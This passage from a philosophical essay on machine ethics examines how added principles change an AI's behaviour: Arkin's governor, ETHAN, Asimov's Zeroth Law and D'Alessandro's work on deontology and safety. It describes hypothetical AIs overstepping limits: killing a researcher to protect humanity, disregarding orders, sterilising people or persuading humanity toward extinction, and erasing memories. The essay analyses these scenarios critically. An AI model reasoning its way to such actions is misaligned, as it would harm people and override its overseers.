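In one simulation, a robot helicopter predicts no civilian casualties and drops a guided bomb, which kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The factor *a* for this mission is 0.75. The simulation's other figures were arbitrary, so this example uses simpler ones. Suppose each civilian death adds 10 to *β*, each death beyond the number the mission allows adds another 20, and the damage to the building adds 10. If the mission allows no civilian deaths and *θ* is zero, *β* is 20 + 40 + 10 = 70, and guilt rises by 0.75 × 70 = 52.5. On a more important mission, with *a* at 0.25, the same deaths and damage would add 17.5.

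As guilt rises, the adaptor switches off the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. If bombs have a limit of 30 and missiles a limit of 60, the first mission continues without bombs, and the second continues with every weapon. At the maximum level of guilt, the robot loses all its weapons but can still do reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission. Operators can override the restriction if they accept responsibility and submit to an external review.

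### What one-way updating can repair

The adaptor does not write new prohibitions, but it has a similar effect, because it can only remove lethal actions from those available. If *P*₀ is the set of lethal actions the robot may take at the start of a mission, and *P*₁, *P*₂ and so on are the sets after each update, then

*P*₀ ⊇ *P*₁ ⊇ *P*₂ ⊇ …

A wrong action that is in *P*₀ may drop out later. A right action that is missing from *P*₀ can never enter. Updating of this kind can therefore make up for a missing prohibition but not for a missing obligation. (GenEth also begins by excluding nothing, but it can add new clauses as well as tighten old ones.)

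Even for missing prohibitions, the repair is crude. Suppose the designers forgot to protect hospitals, and a bomb damages one more than the robot predicted. The adaptor may disable the robot's bombs, which protects the next hospital from bombs but not from the robot's other weapons. It also stops the robot from bombing legitimate targets.

The adaptor may also fail to register the harm, because its own list of harms covers only casualties among civilians and friendly troops and damage to civilian property. If the rule against shooting soldiers who surrender is missing and the robot shoots them, their deaths add nothing to guilt unless a person complains, because they are enemy soldiers. The robot's self-assessment also doesn't detect damage that the robot forecast correctly. If the robot expects to destroy a shrine and does so, the difference between forecast and result is zero.

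The system is even less able to correct a missing duty to act. The self-assessment begins only after the robot has fired, so a drone that watches the lorry shell the village has nothing to assess. If its commanders enter a criticism, its guilt value rises and it may lose a weapon, which makes it less able to stop the next lorry. A false report of civilian deaths can have the same effect, since only an override restores the weapon before the mission ends. Only the people who review the mission afterwards can add an obligation.

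These limits may be acceptable in an armed robot, because a wrongful killing cannot be undone, while other forces may be able to deal with a target that the robot leaves alone. But Arkin and colleagues consider the governor and adaptor suitable for homes and healthcare too, where this argument is much weaker. Suppose a care robot bruises a man while lifting him, and an adaptor switches off its lifting arm. If he falls that night and nobody else is in the house, the robot cannot lift him off the floor.

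### When every top-ranked principle must agree

Baum, Hermanns and Speith (2019), in *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability*, propose a more general way to filter a machine's options. Their example is a hospital robot that serves three patients in separate rooms and can either answer a request or recharge its battery. Suppose the robot has enough power to resuscitate the patient in front of it but not to return to the charger afterwards, and other patients will probably need resuscitation later. Maximising expected benefit may favour leaving to recharge, but Baum and colleagues think the robot should save the patient who needs it now. They add that people would not trust a robot they had seen turn away from a patient.

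In their framework, each principle applies in certain situations and permits some of the options. The principles are ranked, with ties allowed. In a given situation, the robot considers only the highest-ranked principles that apply, and an option is permissible only if all of them permit it. In symbols, the permitted set is the intersection

Perm(*ψ*₁) ∩ Perm(*ψ*₂) ∩ … ∩ Perm(*ψ*ₖ)

where *ψ*₁ to *ψ*ₖ are those principles. If none applies, every option is permissible, so the default is permissive. The robot then picks the permitted option with the greatest expected benefit.

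The effect of adding a principle depends on its rank. If it ranks equally with the principles already deciding the case, it cannot enlarge the set of permitted options, because an option must satisfy every principle of that rank. It may leave the set unchanged, shrink it, or empty it. Suppose the robot has a principle that it must answer life-threatening requests, and its designers add another of equal rank, that it must recharge whenever it would otherwise be stranded. For the patient who needs resuscitation, the first permits only answering and the second permits only recharging, so no option satisfies both. Baum and colleagues recognise that such dilemmas can arise and leave open what the robot should do in one. They say that a machine that must never stop operating needs principles that cannot conflict in this way.

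A principle added at a higher rank has a different effect, because it decides the case in place of the principles that did so before. If the robot had only the battery rule, it would have to recharge. If the designers then added a higher-ranked duty to save lives, it would have to answer. The addition makes a forbidden option compulsory, so this framework can supply a missing duty to act, which Arkin's adaptor cannot do.

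The replacement can also undo a rule that the designers wanted to keep. Suppose the robot has a third option, waiting in the corridor, and the battery rule permits only recharging. The designers then add a higher-ranked rule against blocking the corridor, which forbids waiting but permits the other two options. The battery rule no longer applies, so the robot is now permitted to answer a trivial request even if doing so strands it.

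Baum and colleagues mention a more lenient alternative, in which an option is permissible if at least one of the highest-ranked applicable principles permits it. The permitted set is then a union instead of an intersection, and the robot facing the dilemma could either answer or recharge. But a union makes it harder to fix a missing prohibition, because adding a principle that forbids an option has no effect if another of equal rank already permits it.

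This assumes that the robot knows which principles apply, but it does not know how urgent a request is, because patients could otherwise get faster service by exaggerating. Baum and colleagues therefore replace the strict filter with a weighing of arguments, in which each principle counts according to its rank and the probability that it applies. Depending on the weights, several minor principles may outweigh a major one.

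### Choosing the least bad plan

An armed drone can always hold its fire, so the governor never has to choose between two prohibited attacks. But if an aircraft's engine fails, doing nothing leads to a crash. Dennis, Fisher and others built a system called ETHAN for such emergencies. They assume that testing has already made the aircraft's behaviour ethical in normal operation. In an emergency, planning software proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it would violate, such as those against colliding with people, colliding with other aircraft or breaking the rules of the air. ETHAN then uses an ethical policy for the situation to rank the plans by their violations, and chooses the highest-ranked plan.

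This procedure gives an answer even when every plan breaks a rule, but a missing principle can make a bad plan appear to break none. Suppose the aircraft can land safely on an empty field by breaking a minor rule of the air, or obey every rule and crash into an empty house. If no principle concerns buildings, the second plan has no violations, so ETHAN chooses to crash into the house. If it had a principle about buildings that ranked above the minor rule, it would choose the field.

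The ETHAN team used model checking, which systematically explores a program's possible behaviours, to verify that ETHAN follows its policy, and in particular that it violates a principle only when every other available plan is worse. The choice of the house would pass this check, because "worse" means worse according to the policy. Verification of this kind can show that a program applies its list of principles correctly, but it can't detect a missing principle, because the policy used as the standard lacks that principle too.

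ETHAN also depends on the plans that the other software proposes. If that software never suggests the field, a complete list of principles will not help. Dennis and Fisher call most such systems reactive, because they veto or rank proposals without making any. They report that researchers at the Bristol Robotics Lab were trying to go further, with an ethical layer that requests more options when none of the existing ones is good enough. Such a layer could help the hospital robot. If the robot could stay to resuscitate the patient and call a nurse to bring a spare battery, it would satisfy both principles.

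## Adding a duty to protect humanity

When the designers of the hospital robot added a higher-ranked duty, that duty, instead of the battery rule, determined the outcome of the case. The best-known addition of this kind is in Isaac Asimov's novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), where his robots acquire a duty to protect humanity as a whole. It ranks above the three laws that had governed them since the 1940s.

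### The three laws

Asimov worked out the original laws in 1940 with the science fiction writer and editor John W. Campbell. In order of priority, they say roughly this:

1. A robot must not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. It must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. It must protect itself, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

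In *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, Roger Clarke (1993) treats the stories as thought experiments in design. The laws' exceptions put the laws in a lexical order, so no command can oblige a robot to injure someone, and a robot apparently has to let people dismantle it if they tell it to.

The First Law contains two duties, one not to injure people and one to rescue them. In one story, robots keep rescuing people whose work briefly exposes them to fairly harmless radiation, so officials obtain some robots without the duty to rescue. Removing this duty also weakens the duty not to injure. Such a robot could let go of a heavy weight above someone's head, knowing that it could catch the weight in time, but nothing would then oblige it to do so. Roger MacBride Allen's authorised sequels, which began with *Caliban* in 1993, include a faction of robots without the duty to rescue, according to SF Encyclopedia's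 *Laws of Robotics*.

Asimov doesn't always keep to the lexical order. In "Runaround", the story that introduced the laws, they work more like weights. A robot with a strong tendency to protect itself receives a weak order to approach something dangerous, and it ends up circling the danger at the distance where the order and the tendency balance. Under a strict ranking, even the weakest order would override self-protection, and the robot would keep approaching.

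### A law above the First

The First Law protects individuals. As Clarke explains, a robot that interpreted it strictly would protect one person even if this put the survival of humanity at risk. Asimov had noticed the problem by 1950, when he wrote about machines that cared about the good of humanity because of the First Law. In *Robots and Empire*, a robot that senses a coming catastrophe complains that it can only follow the laws. The robots eventually formulate the Zeroth Law, which forbids a robot to injure humanity or, through inaction, let humanity come to harm. The other three laws then apply only where they don't conflict with it.

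The Zeroth Law allows a robot to injure a person to protect humanity and, because it also covers inaction, requires the robot to do so if nothing else will work. For example, a robot might mistakenly conclude that a virologist's research is going to wipe out the human race. The original laws would forbid the robot to kill her, whatever it believed about her research, but the revised laws require it to kill her if it sees no other way to stop the research. It must also disregard her colleagues if they order it to leave her alone.

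The robot would also struggle to make this judgement. A human roboticist in the novel objects that one can see an injury to a person, but humanity is an abstraction, and asks, "Can you point to humanity?" Clarke adds that probabilities are far harder to estimate for large groups than for individuals. He also notes that Asimov sometimes uses "humanity" to mean all individual people and sometimes to mean something beyond them, which survives the loss of a person as a tapestry survives the loss of a thread.

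Lexical order makes mistakes about small probabilities especially harmful. Suppose that killing an innocent person would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a trillion. With 8 billion people alive, the killing would save 0.008 lives on average and end one. A robot that added up lives would refuse. But if any avoidable risk to humanity counts as harm to humanity, a robot that puts the Zeroth Law strictly first has to kill. The First Law would then matter only when two options carried exactly the same risk to humanity, which hardly ever happens.

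Clarke expects robots with the revised laws to become more paternalistic. In the later novels, a telepathic robot manipulates people into solving problems, and the laws would allow it to erase the memories of anyone who discovered its powers. Asimov's laws include no duty to respect autonomy. They give weight to people's choices only through the duty to obey orders, which now ranks below two duties to prevent harm.

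### Other gaps in Asimov's laws

Clarke also looked for laws that the stories seem to assume without stating. His extended set includes these additions:

- A Meta-Law allows a robot to act only if its actions are subject to the laws. It is meant for a robot that a fault might otherwise release from them.
- Robots must obey and protect the robots placed in charge of them. Asimov's laws regulate dealings with humans and say little about how large numbers of robots should work together.
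- A robot must do the job it was programmed for, unless a higher law forbids this. Otherwise, people would have to keep giving it instructions.
- A Procreation Law forbids a robot to help design or build another robot that is not subject to the laws.

The duty to do one's job ranks below the laws about harm and obedience, so adding it cannot change what those laws already require or forbid. This makes it much safer than the Zeroth Law, but also weaker. If Asimov had ranked the duty to protect humanity last, his robots would still have had to let humanity die rather than injure one person.

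Clarke did not think his extended set would always produce appropriate behaviour, and he saw the need for so many extra laws as a warning. He also pointed out that the original laws do not recognise animals, plants or other intelligent beings. The Zeroth Law does not recognise them either.

A murder in Asimov's fiction shows a gap that further duties for robots might not fill. Someone tells one robot to add a chemical to a glass of milk and another to serve the milk. The drinker dies, although neither robot knowingly harmed anyone. The person who gave the orders is responsible, and perhaps the people who let the robots work this way are too.

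The Murphy-Woods alternative laws, as *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) calls them, date from 2009 and begin with a duty on humans. Under the first law, humans may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. The second replaces obedience with a duty to respond to people as their roles require, so a robot could ignore a hacker. The third requires that the robot have enough independence to protect itself, as long as it can hand over control smoothly. *Bridging the Ethical Gap* objects that these laws, like Asimov's, assume that a robot can make moral decisions. The objection fits the second law, because the robot has to judge what each role requires, but under the first law humans decide whether to deploy the robot.

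More recently, Dariusz Jemielniak (2025), a professor at Kozminski University, wrote that it would be a very good start if AI systems at least tried to follow Asimov's guidelines, but he proposed adding a fourth law against deception. The new law reads, "A robot or AI must not deceive a human by impersonating a human being" (Berkman Klein Center, 2025). It responds to deepfakes, disinformation and fraud, whereas Asimov was mainly concerned with physical harm and obedience. It would forbid the conduct of a robot in one of Asimov's own stories, who passes as a man and stands for public office. His opponent can't expose him by his behaviour, because a robot that follows the three laws acts just like a good human being.

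The legal scholar Frank Pasquale had already proposed something similar. In *Why we must democratize AI to invest in human prosperity*, an interview with Selinger (2021), he gave four new laws of robotics, one of which is that machines should not "counterfeit humanity". This could cover more than Jemielniak's law, since a care robot with a lifelike face and a sigh in its voice might counterfeit humanity even if it told everyone it was a machine.

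A law against impersonation also needs a place in the order of laws. If it ranked below the duty to obey, a fraudster could order a chatbot to pose as a bank clerk. Only the First Law could prevent this, and only if "harm" included losing one's savings. If it ranked above the duty to obey, the chatbot would refuse, but it might also refuse some innocent requests. Sloan (2026), in *The fourth law*, wonders whether a company could train its models so deeply that they could not pretend to be anything other than AI. He sees a difficulty when someone asks for help writing a message, since the recipient may believe a person wrote every word.

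### Moral behaviour and safe behaviour

Asimov's robots eventually protect humanity because a law requires them to. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, the philosopher William D'Alessandro (2024) asks whether a powerful AI with respectable moral duties would be safe without such a law. He focuses on deontology, the family of theories, including Ross's, on which our duties do not rest mainly on the good consequences of our acts.

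D'Alessandro calls an AI morally aligned only if it has a set of rules with a good claim to be called moral, that largely guides what the AI does and can assess almost any action the AI might take. The last condition is close to verdict completeness. In his example, an AI can choose between A, B, C and D, but its rules cover only A, which is fairly good, and B, which is fairly bad. The AI may do something terrible if it ignores morality and picks from all four, or pass up something much better if it chooses A because A is the better of the two it can assess.

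D'Alessandro calls an AI safe if it does not unduly harm or endanger humans. An AI can be safe without being moral, like a chatbot that lies to and insults a few researchers who aren't bothered by it. It can also conform to a moral theory without being safe, like a utilitarian machine that sacrifices many test subjects for the greater good. D'Alessandro leaves open what counts as undue harm in ordinary cases and concentrates on catastrophes such as human extinction. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) points out that the term *AI safety* often has this narrower meaning. A designer who adopted it could disregard the harm to Jemielniak's fraud victims.

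When the two goals conflict and a catastrophe is possible, D'Alessandro would put safety first. Extinction is irreversible, and nobody can be certain that an AI has the right moral principles and applies them correctly. There may also be no moral truths to align it with, or people may have good non-moral reasons to survive. He gives some credence, too, to Bernard Williams's view that people should be loyal to humanity. Williams thought we would be right to resist even wise and benevolent aliens who concluded that the universe would be better without us.

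In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) objects to this priority, arguing that if AI systems were persons, designing them to put human interests before their own would be ethically equivalent to creating a race of slaves, however happily they served. The objection applies only to machines that are persons. Asimov also left out any duty to the machines, since his robots have no claims against the people who give them orders.

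### An argument against creating people

Many deontologists think that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. On this view, you may not kill one person to save another, though you may perhaps kill one to save a million. D'Alessandro calls this the harm-benefit asymmetry. It seems a promising principle for a safe machine, but he uses it to strengthen an argument by the philosopher David Benatar that having children is wrong:

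1. Having a child brings into existence someone who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. To cause pain is to harm, and to cause pleasure is to benefit.
3. By the asymmetry, a harmful act is wrong unless it does dramatically more good than harm.
4. The child can't expect dramatically more good than harm from being born.
5. It is therefore wrong to have children.

Benatar's version depends on the claim that most lives are very bad, but D'Alessandro's also applies to lives that are good on the whole. Suppose a child can expect 300 units of pleasure and 100 units of pain. If the asymmetry requires benefits to be at least ten times as great as harms, creating the child is wrong, because it would take 1,000 units of pleasure to justify the pain. If benefits need only be twice as great, 200 units are enough, and creating the child is permissible. Ross gave no ratio, so a programmer who wanted to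 implement his view would have to choose one.

D'Alessandro considers making deontology safer by choosing a low ratio. He worries that as the ratio approaches one, the theory starts to look like consequentialism, which judges acts by their results.

The third premise is open to doubt. A father who takes his small daughter sledging knows that the cold will hurt her hands, but that her enjoyment will be about three times as great as the pain. Few people would say that it had to be ten times as great to justify the trip. A deontologist could therefore restrict the asymmetry to cases where one person is harmed and another benefits. The argument would then fail, because the child who feels the pain of a life also has the pleasure. This restriction doesn't answer a second argument by Benatar, about the harm that new people will do to others.

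Most people who found that their principles ruled out having children would probably give up the principles. D'Alessandro fears that an AI might not. People have common sense, doubts and neighbours to stop them from acting on a disastrous theory, but he does not think we can rely on such things to restrain an AI.

D'Alessandro thinks other kinds of deontology can also lead to trouble. Some theories forbid imposing serious harm on people without their consent, which unborn children cannot give. Others deny that numbers matter when harms fall on different people. One way to apply such a theory is to toss a weighted coin. D'Alessandro calculates that if the choice were between losing half the population and losing everyone, the coin would leave a one-in-three chance of extinction.

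### Duties about one's own future acts

An AI that thinks it wrong to create people need not stop us from doing so. Most deontologists hold that duties are agent-relative: each agent must avoid doing wrong itself but need not reduce total wrongdoing. On this view, it is wrong to kill one person to prevent someone else from killing five. An AI with agent-relative duties could just refuse to help people have children.

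The danger returns if the duties cover the AI's own future acts. Suppose it expects people to use it later to help settle other galaxies or create vast numbers of digital minds. It would regard these as terrible wrongs, and they would be its own. What it does about them depends on how it interprets a duty to ensure that it never commits such a wrong:

- It may try to commit as few wrongs as possible in total. Its best plan may then be to kill or disable everyone now alive before they can use it.
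- It may try to commit as few wrongs as possible without doing anything wrong in the process. It would then rule out killing, but it might consider non-lethal sterilisation permissible, or set out to persuade world leaders that people should stop having children.

D'Alessandro illustrates the first interpretation with rough figures. About 10¹⁰ people are alive today, whereas a future civilisation in space might contain 10²³ or even 10³⁸. Even if the AI saw only a one-in-a-million chance of helping to create 10²³ people, the expected number would be 10¹⁷, ten million times the number now alive.

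A rule against doing wrong to prevent wrongdoing could block this reasoning. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes such a rule in its constitution for a deontological agent. The rule forbids breaking moral constraints even to prevent similar or greater violations "by others", so it does not cover an agent that does wrong today to prevent its own wrongs tomorrow. Adding "or by oneself" would cover this case.

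Even with those words, the AI might prefer a world in which nobody does wrong and look for permissible ways to bring it about. D'Alessandro thinks persuasion, which seems acceptable on any moral view, could be dangerous if the AI were extremely good at it. He would consider it a tragedy if the AI persuaded humanity to choose extinction.

### Replies

One referee for D'Alessandro's paper doubted that an AI would feel responsible for what its later versions do, since a person has no special duty to prevent a clone's crimes. D'Alessandro replies in the published version that a modified system may share most of its predecessor's memories and beliefs, which makes it more like the same person after brain surgery than a clone. He adds that even if the modified system counts as someone new, the original might feel responsible for it, as a parent does for a child.

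Another objection was that an AI built to avoid harm so strictly would just switch itself off. D'Alessandro answers that its designers might have made this impossible, perhaps because earlier systems kept shutting down. This is plausible, but the danger then depends on a further design decision, since an AI that could switch itself off would be useless but much less dangerous.

Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill make a related argument, which has also drawn published replies. They argue that almost anything we do, even driving to the shops, slightly changes when some people conceive children, and so which people will exist. We therefore help to cause all the harm in those people's lives, whereas by staying at home we would merely allow harm to happen. If causing harm is much worse than allowing it, we should do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill want this conclusion to make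 deontologists either revise their theory or devote themselves to improving the distant future; they do not recommend inaction.

D'Alessandro accepts Unruh's reply that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, other things being equal, when one's behaviour does not raise anyone's prior risk of harm. A drive to the shops, for example, does not make the future worse for anyone in particular. It is less clear that this reply helps with deliberately having a child, because it is hard to say whether doing so puts someone who would otherwise never exist at greater risk.

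*Deontology, the paralysis argument and altruistic longtermism* argues instead that deontologists have to accept the conclusion about doing as little as possible only if they also have to accept that having children is wrong. Most deontologists reject the claim about having children, so they can reject the conclusion too. This may reassure philosophers, but it doesn't answer D'Alessandro's worry, which is about a machine that accepts that having children is wrong.

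### Adding safety constraints

The obvious repair is to add a set of safety constraints, *S*, to the moral rules *M*. The AI then takes the option that ranks highest under *M* among those that satisfy *S*. D'Alessandro's examples of constraints include never killing people and always obeying certain humans, which resemble Asimov's first two laws. *S* has lexical priority over *M*, as the Zeroth Law has over the other three. The written constitutions of some language models also contain priority rules.

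D'Alessandro doubts that such a system would be coherent. If *M* forbids harm and can only be satisfied by campaigning against having children, but *S* forbids the campaign, he finds it unclear what the AI should do. The lexical order settles this as long as at least one option is safe, and a program can follow it even though it may be incoherent as a moral theory. The AI drops the campaign and chooses the safe option that best satisfies *M*.

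Gaps in *S* are a more practical problem. *M* still implies that creating people is wrong, so the AI will choose whichever option *S* permits that does most to prevent births. If *S* forbids only killing, that option may be sterilisation. If the designers forbid sterilisation too, the AI might turn to another possibility D'Alessandro mentions, which is to buy up the resources people need to live and refuse to sell them at affordable prices.

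Adding Asimov's Zeroth Law, which forbids a robot to harm humanity or let it come to harm, to the set of principles *S* would help only if "humanity" means something more than the individual people. Extinction would then clearly be a harm. If the word means only the individuals, the AI could argue that nobody who ever exists is harmed when a generation has no children.

Some researchers would not always give safety constraints priority. In an example from *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), a delivery robot on a bridge may have to risk pushing someone off in order to rescue a drowning person. Its designers could teach it that the rescue comes first. D'Alessandro could agree about this case, because he gives safety priority only when the risk of catastrophe is large enough.

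### Why a risk threshold is not enough

*S* also has to deal with uncertainty. Almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so the simplest rule, which bans any act with such a chance, would ban almost everything. If a care robot brings a man a glass of water, he may choke on it. If it calls his doctor, she may crash on the way. If doing nothing counts as an act, the rule bans that too, because he may become dehydrated, and the robot has no permissible option. Arkin's governor avoided this problem by treating inaction as always acceptable.

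A more reasonable rule permits an act if the probability that it is safe exceeds some threshold *t*. D'Alessandro points out that any threshold is arbitrary, and that the rule gives no way to choose between two acts that fall below it. Suppose an AI controls a dam during a flood, and *t* is 0.99.

| Option | Probability of being safe | Deaths if it is not safe | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
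| Open the eastern gates | 0.70 | 10 | 3 |
| Open the western gates | 0.80 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Keep all the gates shut | 0.10 | 5,000 | 4,500 |

The rule bans all three options and does not rank them. The designers could tell the AI to lower *t* until the rule permits something. At 0.75, the rule would permit only opening the western gates, because that option is the most likely to be safe. But its expected death toll is 200, compared with 3 for opening the eastern gates. The threshold reflects only how likely a disaster is, not how bad it would be.

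The rule can also go wrong above the threshold. With *t* at 0.99, it bans an act with a 2% chance of seriously injuring one person, but permits an act with a 0.5% chance of killing all 8 billion people, an expected 40 million deaths. The verdict also depends on how one divides a plan into steps. A single step with a 0.5% chance of serious harm is permissible, but 200 independent steps like it have a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). An AI that checked each step separately would carry out a plan it would reject as a whole.

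D'Alessandro quotes the philosopher Mitchell Barrington's five requirements for a better theory. It should prohibit acts that are very likely to violate a duty, whatever their consequences, but let good consequences justify small risks. It should also require the mildest possible violation when one is unavoidable, take small probabilities into account, and put higher-ranking duties before lower ones. According to D'Alessandro, no theory has yet been widely accepted or avoided all the problem cases.

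The dam's designers could get closer by telling the AI to minimise expected deaths whenever the threshold rules out every option. It would then open the eastern gates. But it would still accept the 0.5% chance of extinction, because that act passes the threshold, so the new instruction wouldn't apply. To prevent this, the designers could set a stricter threshold for worse harms, such as a probability of safety above 0.99 when one life is at stake and much closer to 1 when everyone's is. They would then have to decide how strict to make it for each kind of harm, and a threshold strict enough for extinction might again ban almost everything.

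## Explicability as a fifth principle

People added to Asimov's laws by looking for situations that the laws would handle badly. Another way to find a missing principle is to compare the lists that organisations have published. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018) did this in *AI4People* for a European forum on the social impact of AI. They concluded that the four principles of biomedical ethics needed a fifth, which they called explicability.

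### Six documents and 47 principles

In *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, Floridi and Cowls (2019) selected documents that were less than three years old, concerned AI's effect on society as a whole, and came from reputable organisations with at least national scope. The last column of the table shows which of the five principles they did not find in each document.

| Document | Year | Not found |
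|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles | 2017 | – |
| Montreal Declaration | 2017 | – |
| *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineering association IEEE | 2017 | Autonomy, justice |
| Statement by the European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission | 2018 | – |
| Report by the House of Lords committee on AI | 2018 | – |
| Tenets of the Partnership on AI, whose members include companies and charities | 2018 | Autonomy |

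Floridi and Cowls counted 47 principles across the documents. They left out five Asilomar principles about the practicalities of research and five of the Partnership's eight tenets, which they saw as aims for the organisation itself.

Most of the 47 principles fitted under the biomedical headings. Beneficence covered the common good, dignity and sustainability, while non-maleficence covered privacy and security. Justice covered discrimination, shared prosperity and solidarity. Autonomy needed the most adjustment, because patients usually lose the power to decide through illness, whereas people hand decisions to AI willingly. Floridi and Cowls therefore say that people should be able to choose which decisions to hand over and to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot.

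This left terms such as "transparency", "accountability" and "intelligibility", which Floridi and Cowls combined into explicability. Its first part, intelligibility, concerns how a system works, and its second, accountability, concerns who is responsible for the way it works. They thought AI needed this principle because a few people are building technology that changes almost everyone's lives, and only experts, if anyone, can understand it. They also thought the other four principles depended on it. For example, people can't tell whether a system does good or harm without understanding what it does, or decide sensibly whether to delegate a decision to it without knowing how it would make that decision.

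### A list for builders and regulators

These five principles guide the people who build and govern AI. Floridi and colleagues follow them with 20 recommendations, including a European oversight agency, an AI ombudsperson and legal procedures for examining algorithms in court. They noticed that the six documents were less clear about who their principles were meant to guide. A warning against doing harm could apply to the developers or to the technology, to "Frankenstein or his monster".

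*A Misdirected Principle with a Catch* (Robbins, 2019) quotes a version meant for machines, a law of robotics proposed by the writer James Bridle that says a robot must be able to explain itself to humans. A robot can do little to obey this law, because its ability to explain itself depends mostly on how its designers built it. Adding the duty also would not change MedEthEx's advice. The program can cite the same learned rule whether it advises a doctor to accept a refusal or to try again, so the differential for explicability would be zero.

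A duty to be intelligible would matter for a machine that can choose how to reach a decision. Suppose a hospital robot has to send a nurse to one of two patients. It can follow a checklist that the nurse can read, or use an opaque program that is slightly better at predicting which patient is in danger. The duty favours the checklist, but non-maleficence favours the program, so the designers have to decide how much extra risk to accept for an explanation. Accountability is harder to turn into a duty for a machine, because a robot can record who gave each order, but hospitals and courts decide who is responsible for the result.

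### Robbins's objections

Robbins argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. He expects his daughter to explain why she hit her brother, but he doesn't mind if she has no reason for suddenly starting to dance. Similarly, a refused loan calls for an explanation whether a bank clerk or a program refused it, while a move in the board game Go does not.

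He also worries that a general requirement would rule out useful programs. One of his examples is a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. It was right 93% of the time, compared with 73% for human operators, and was about 30 seconds faster. Robbins says this program cannot cause harm, because if it misses a cardiac arrest, the caller is no worse off than without it. In a footnote he mentions a concern that operators may come to rely on it and overlook cases they would otherwise have noticed. The program is therefore not harmless, but it may still save many more lives than are lost because of it. Floridi and colleagues had in any case limited their recommendation on explanations to systems that make "socially significant decisions".

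Robbins's last objection concerns completeness more directly. To check a program's explanation for refusing a loan, someone has to know which considerations are acceptable. But he argues that a lender who knows this can write those considerations into an ordinary program and does not need machine learning.

But it is much easier to check a reason than to write a complete list of reasons. A loan officer who sees an applicant's height among the grounds for refusal will know at once that something is wrong, even if she had never thought to forbid its use. She may still be unable to list everything that should count or say how much weight each item should have. GenEth relied on the same difference, since its users could judge cases before they had a list of duties. Explanations may therefore be most useful when the people checking them do not have a complete list.

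### A principle or a means to the other four

In medical ethics, the dispute has mostly been about whether the original four principles already cover explicability. Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2022), in *Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, argued that they do, based on statements by professional bodies in radiology. Adams (2023), who disagrees with them in *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*, summarises their reasoning as follows. Beneficence and non-maleficence require human oversight, which depends on explanations. Respect for autonomy requires that patients understand how their condition was assessed, and justice requires that they have a fair chance to appeal.

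In *Should explainability be a fifth ethical principle in AI ethics?*, Cortese, Cozman and colleagues (2023) extend this argument beyond medicine. They think a principle should be a basic norm that supports other norms, whereas people want explanations of AI to avoid harm, treat others fairly or make informed choices. They call explainability an "epistemic requirement", something people need to know to follow a principle.

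One test for a new duty, described in the section on Ross, is that it must not be merely a means to fulfilling another. Explicability seems to fail this test on Floridi and Cowls's own account, since they value it for enabling the other four principles. Adams accepts that explicability is subordinate to them but denies that this disqualifies it. In his view, a principle can also belong in the set because it connects general moral theories with practical decisions. He compares explicability to the philosopher Joseph DeMarco's "mutuality principle", under which people should try to prevent conflicts between the four principles.

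Adams's main example is based on a real model that predicted how likely patients with pneumonia were to die. The model predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma, because the asthmatic patients in its training data had received aggressive intensive care. A hospital that relied on such a model might treat asthmatics as outpatients, denying them the treatment that had kept such patients alive. Developers can correct this error once somebody notices it, but an opaque model may contain others. Adams thinks a doctor who knew this and used the model anyway would be acting irresponsibly.

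That seems right, but the four principles can explain why. Cortese and colleagues apply non-maleficence to risks as well as actual injuries, so a doctor who exposes patients to unknown errors already violates it. The example shows that explanations are important, but not that they need their own principle.

Adams also considers the objection that doctors often cannot explain their own judgements, so a principle of explicability would either condemn much of ordinary medicine or apply a double standard. He replies that one can find the reasons for a doctor's decision in the norms and training that shaped it, even if the doctor cannot state them. This reply works better for habits that a whole profession shares than for one doctor's hunch about one patient.

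Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, proposes treating explicability as a prima facie duty. Other duties could then override it, as they presumably would for the cardiac arrest program. But Cheon says explicability serves the warranted trust of people affected by decisions and the autonomy of those who make them, which again makes it sound like a means to other ends.

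### A diagnosis without reasons

If explicability is a separate principle, something should still be wrong when a system satisfies the other four principles but nobody can explain it. Robbins discusses programs that classify photographs of moles as malignant or harmless, and notes that one of them performed poorly on dark skin. Suppose a hospital has fixed this problem. Its program is more accurate than its dermatologists for every skin colour, and it is free to all patients. The hospital takes responsibility for any mistakes. It also tells patients that nobody can explain the program's results, and offers them an appointment with a dermatologist instead. A woman chooses the program, which correctly classifies her mole as harmless, but nobody can tell her why when she asks.

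It is hard to say how anyone has wronged her. She knew that she would get no reasons and preferred the more accurate test. The case becomes troubling if the hospital never told her that the program was opaque, because it then failed to respect her autonomy. It also becomes troubling if the program denies her treatment and she cannot appeal, because the hospital has then arguably treated her unjustly. The case therefore supports the view that explicability matters because of the other four principles.

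The test is sharper when the programs differ only slightly in accuracy, like Ross's comparison of 1,000 and 1,001 units of good. Suppose a second program's only advantage is that it explains its results, and it misses one more cancer in every 100,000 photographs. Someone who values explanations only as a means should choose the opaque program. Someone who thinks patients are owed explanations for their own sake may accept the extra missed cancer. Few people would give up accuracy for explanations when checking moles, but doing so is less strange for prison sentences, where many would say that a prisoner is owed reasons even if they could not change the result. According to Cortese and colleagues, Ursin and colleagues accept that patients may value correct procedure whatever the outcome, but attribute this to justice and autonomy.

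For someone writing a principle set, a principle's name matters less than what lowers its score. If justice covers only the distribution of benefits and burdens, withholding reasons from a prisoner does not lower the justice score, so the list needs another principle. Adding explicability would count the same fault twice if justice already includes a right to reasons.

### What agreement among guidelines can show

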